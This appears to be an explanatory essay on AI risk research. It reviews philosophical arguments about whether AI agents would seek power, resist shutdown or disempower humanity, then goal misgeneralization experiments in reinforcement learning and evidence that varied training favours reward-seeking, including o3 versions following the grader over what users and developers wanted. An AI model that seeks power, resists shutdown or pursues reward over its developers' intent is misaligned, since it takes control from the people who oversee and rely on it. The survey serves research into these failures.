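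Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but he doesn't think he came close to being that person. He could also have blackmailed or murdered her, and with those options included, the great majority of rearrangements favour a crime. Yet the extra options make him hardly any more likely to be a criminal. He expects much the same of a superintelligent AI with imperfect training but a reasonable ability to learn values.

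Thorstad is right that a share of rearrangements is not a probability. His optimism about training is a separate claim with weaker evidence. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer that aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows the model could identify what people would object to, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the power to act. Giving simple goals more weight, as Ofer proposed, would not necessarily help Thorstad's case. Turner once suggested that power-seeking goals might make up most of the probability under that weighting too.

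By January 2026 Turner himself was arguing that nobody can predict power-seeking without assumptions about how an AI chooses its plans. He was responding to Zack M. Davis and Rob Bensinger, who write about AI risk. Davis had said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Bensinger had argued that carrying out a randomly chosen plan that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as running a human brain on a computer, would very probably kill everyone.

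Turner pointed out that this is a claim about most plans for one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. He also argued that it assumes something about the AI's psychology. The world determines how much harder it is to succeed safely, but whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success for the sake of safety depends on the AI. Even "a random plan" assumes some way of choosing plans, and an AI that hates lying will choose differently from one that hates people.

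The best reply came from a commenter who compared the problem to two equal containers of gas with a sliding door between them. If you close the door, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55 percent of the particles on the left, and the natural explanation is that very few arrangements are that lopsided. This is still a reasonable explanation even though you could, in principle, track every particle and move the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction. So Turner would need to show that the ways people actually build AI select for safe plans strongly enough to overcome their rarity, not just that an AI could choose one. The commenter left open whether AI is like the gas in this respect.

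Turner and the commenter agreed that the selection process matters, but counting can't settle how well training selects. Training is certainly less blind than random selection. Thorstad's argument works only if it is much better than that, at least where shutdown and human control are concerned.

### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad argues that even if power is useful for most goals an AI might have, this is far from enough to show that AI would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that avoiding shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying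 to take over, but not why the AI would try.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had predicted. He also found that agents tend to favour choices that give them more choices later. But he concluded that they are no more likely than not to promote their own survival or acquire resources. Gallow explained in a comment that the biases can conflict, because an action that opens up more choices also tends to make the future less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger in a given case. He also argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

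A critic on LessWrong objected that Gallow's models contain nothing that resembles gaining resources or improving one's own abilities, so they can't show that agents have no tendency to do these things. The objection is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing argument that agents do have this tendency.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximize a sum of rewards over time and lets them have any utility function over final outcomes. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give those outcomes. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take the first. If the first choice extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, even at some risk. Survival nearly always counts as more power, because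 a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, and then which option offers more power can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees success, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict what both agents do.

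These conflicts matter less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent of this kind, nothing is better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So instrumental convergence is a better guide to what an AI would do if it had a good chance of taking control of everything than to what it would do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking more power requires sacrifices and is risky.

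One agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it. An AI whose goals conflict with ours would be in that position. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when such an agent would have reason to disempower everyone else.

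## The goal misgeneralization experiments and later tests of them

The power-seeking theorems take an agent's goal as given. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a correct reward, then tested them in a changed version of the game to find out which goal they had learned (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Most of the games in the 2021 experiments came from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few levels. Each agent usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

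The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains two networks together. The actor, which is the policy, takes in the screen image and picks a move. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that point on. PPO makes the actor slightly more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than the critic predicted, and slightly less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. It also limits how much the actor can change in one update. The critic is used only during training, since the actor can play the game without it.

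### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points, and collecting it ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

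The agent had trained on levels with many different layouts, but the position of the coin never varied. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. An agent that only runs right will sometimes miss the coin in those levels and earn nothing, so training favours agents that look for it.

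An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it on the way. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent that had only ever seen coins at the right end missed fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see them would, so it did not ignore the coin entirely, although it mostly behaved as if it did.

This detail may not be robust. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also found that the agent ran to the end of the level. But their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it hit coins only by accident. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and either might explain the difference. Training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make their agent collect coins anywhere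 in the level.

### Cheese, gems and keys

In the next game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random in a small region around the corner. This helped less than they expected, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

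Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent first learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials where the red line did not block the way to the gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

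In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, which is the only way to earn reward. Each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

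Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. The result resembles the lamp and button example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, but an agent that pursued keys could still do very well in training.

### Two different wrong goals

The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues investigated this by looking at the critic and the actor separately.

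They showed the critic 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They also traced which pixels most affected the critic's estimates. The end wall affected the estimates at least as much as the coin did, although this method couldn't rule out that the coin had some effect.

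The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to go right, while the critic learned to value the wall.

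This is the most informative of the experiments because it shows that errors can enter at two stages. The critic learned a proxy for the reward, and the actor learned a proxy for the critic's value estimates. Nobody could have told the two proxies apart in training, since an agent that goes right always ends up at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the right one.

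### When does behaviour count as having a goal?

To say that an agent pursued the wrong goal, you need a way to tell this apart from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent heads for a goal, and the probability of the path is averaged over a list of possible goals. The second is that it follows a fixed rule, such as turning left whenever it faces a wall, and the probability is averaged over all possible rules. If the reward is low at test time but the paths are more probable on average under the goal explanation, the agent's goal has misgeneralized. The same calculation also shows which goals best explain the path.

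They checked this in a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were simply squares to reach. They wrote a program to generate four kinds of path:

| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a route it knows | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

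The definition classified all four correctly. But the second path came from a script that imitated the maze agent, and the researchers did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to choose a sensible list of goals and assign each a prior probability. For CoinRun, the claim that the agent had a goal is based on watching it play and on tests such as the permeable wall.

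Shah and colleagues give a looser definition that covers any learning system. They also require that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, at least after a little extra tuning. Without this condition, a robot might count as having the wrong goal if it went to the wrong room because it couldn't open the door to the right one.

### Was the agent wrong?

If the coin is at the right end of every training level, "go right" and "get the coin" fit the reward equally well, and only the designers' intentions make one of them wrong. The yellow gem is the clearest example, because a person who had only been rewarded for reaching yellow lines might well choose the gem too.

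Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They call it underspecification, and say designers may have to supply more information to single out the intended goal. Without that information, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable whenever the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm don't match what the designers want.

The objection correctly identifies a cause, but the result is still a problem because no one can tell from a perfect training score which goal the agent has. The objection also doesn't apply to every case. The cheese agent kept relying on location when the corner no longer guaranteed a reward, and the keys agent never earned anything for picking up a key.

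Shah and colleagues built another case where the training data did distinguish the goals. Their agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. An agent that always preferred shields would have done nearly as well in the short episodes as one that collected apples when it should. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

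### Failures outside simple games

In these examples, the researchers had designed the environment to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody had planned. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

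Shah and colleagues' language-model example used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though they had instructed it to give the answer once it knew all the values. They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. Gopher's behavior could just as naturally be described as copying the pattern of the examples. Their definition allows that description because it doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally.

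They were less sure whether goal misgeneralization explained why InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model might have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to answer every question informatively. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured the advice, in which case the reward was at fault. It can be hard to tell which of the two happened in a real product.

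Shah and colleagues say that their examples give little information about how common goal misgeneralization is, because they designed many of them to show it. The examples do show that it can happen in quite different kinds of systems.

### A claim to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claimed to have solved the problem in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any new reward information. Their agent first trained in the usual way, with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw in these levels with the training levels and produced two guesses about the true reward, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a picture representing each guess and chose the coin. The agent then trained on levels with randomly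 placed coins, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

They tested four agents on levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| New agent, pursuing both guesses equally | 65.42% |
| New agent, after a person chose the guess | 71.70% |

Raw scores can be misleading, since the policy in the first row has no information about coins and still gets more than half of them. The new agent did improve on the standard agent, and it sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind. But "solved" is too strong when the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not compare it with an agent trained with randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those failures came from the wrong goal and how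 many from getting killed or stuck.

Their best result also needed a person to choose the right goal. That choice is only one bit of information, but it is the bit missing from the training data. The version without this help still did better than the standard agent, although it had the advantage of seeing the new kind of level before the test.

### Training on the worst cases

Adding varied levels works if you know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a training method that could find the important levels itself.

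They first proved that ordinary training can fail even when some levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and only 1 percent of levels distinguish the cheese from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other 99 percent, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once an agent's average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce that agent. The theorem shows only that this is possible, because it makes no assumption about inductive biases.

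Their alternative uses regret, the difference between what an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. The training method, known as minimax regret, looks for the agent that does best against an opponent who picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If an agent ignores the cheese, the opponent can keep picking levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

A second theorem guarantees that this works if training comes close enough to its target. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has no regret anywhere. An agent within 0.01 of that standard has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels the opponent could choose. This includes the mix it meets after training, as long as that mix contains only levels the opponent could use.

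Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-based mazes. Ordinary training misgeneralized in two of them, one with cheese in the corner and one with keys and chests, until about 10 percent of the training levels separated the goals. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough. The share needed therefore varies between environments, and the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere.

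The regret-based methods stored the levels in which the agent had fallen furthest short of the highest possible reward, and trained on those more often. With cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced the intended behaviour when 1 percent of levels distinguished the goals. The best method also edited levels to make similar ones, and it used an exact calculation of the highest possible reward. It worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

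That exact calculation would rarely be available in real training. When the method instead estimated the highest possible reward from the agent's best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there. The method also depends on the reward being correct in rare levels, where designers may have thought about it least carefully.

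### Predicting what an agent will want

Langosco and colleagues had suggested studying which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then trained again, usually on a different one. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times in each of 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

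Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. But when Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, the scores correctly predicted, for 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Guessing would be right for about 50 percent. This is better evidence of something like a goal than a single agent running past a coin, because it shows a stable pattern across many choices.

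Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the gem and the line. The objects and mazes were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that no simple rule predicts which feature an agent will follow.

Agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second had none of those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and limited the formation of new ones. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked well even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

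The experiment used small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so it doesn't show that language models, which also go through several stages of training, behave the same way. If they do, later training on the right goal won't necessarily remove an earlier goal.

### The limits of varied training

Varied training is the most successful remedy in this work. It fixed the CoinRun agent and the shield collector, and minimax regret is a way to find the right variety automatically. Shah and colleagues had already pointed out that designers can't anticipate every difference between training and deployment that will matter. For example, an assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners before the pandemic might have learned to get her into restaurants whether or not she wanted to go.

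In recent work on language models, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It raises a different concern, predicting that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis using an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if training was varied enough.

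Turner had conceded this possibility, since reward is what different tasks have in common. Running right is rewarded in CoinRun but not in a maze, whereas working out what earns reward helps in both. With more games, the agent gets less practice at each one, and the general strategy has a greater advantage.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

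If the prediction is right, variety in training can replace one proxy with another that is harder to detect. Moving the coin separates the goal "get the coin" from "go right", but not from "do whatever earns reward", because those two goals agree whenever the reward is correct. They lead to different behaviour only when the reward is wrong, and in those cases training favours the agent that seeks reward.
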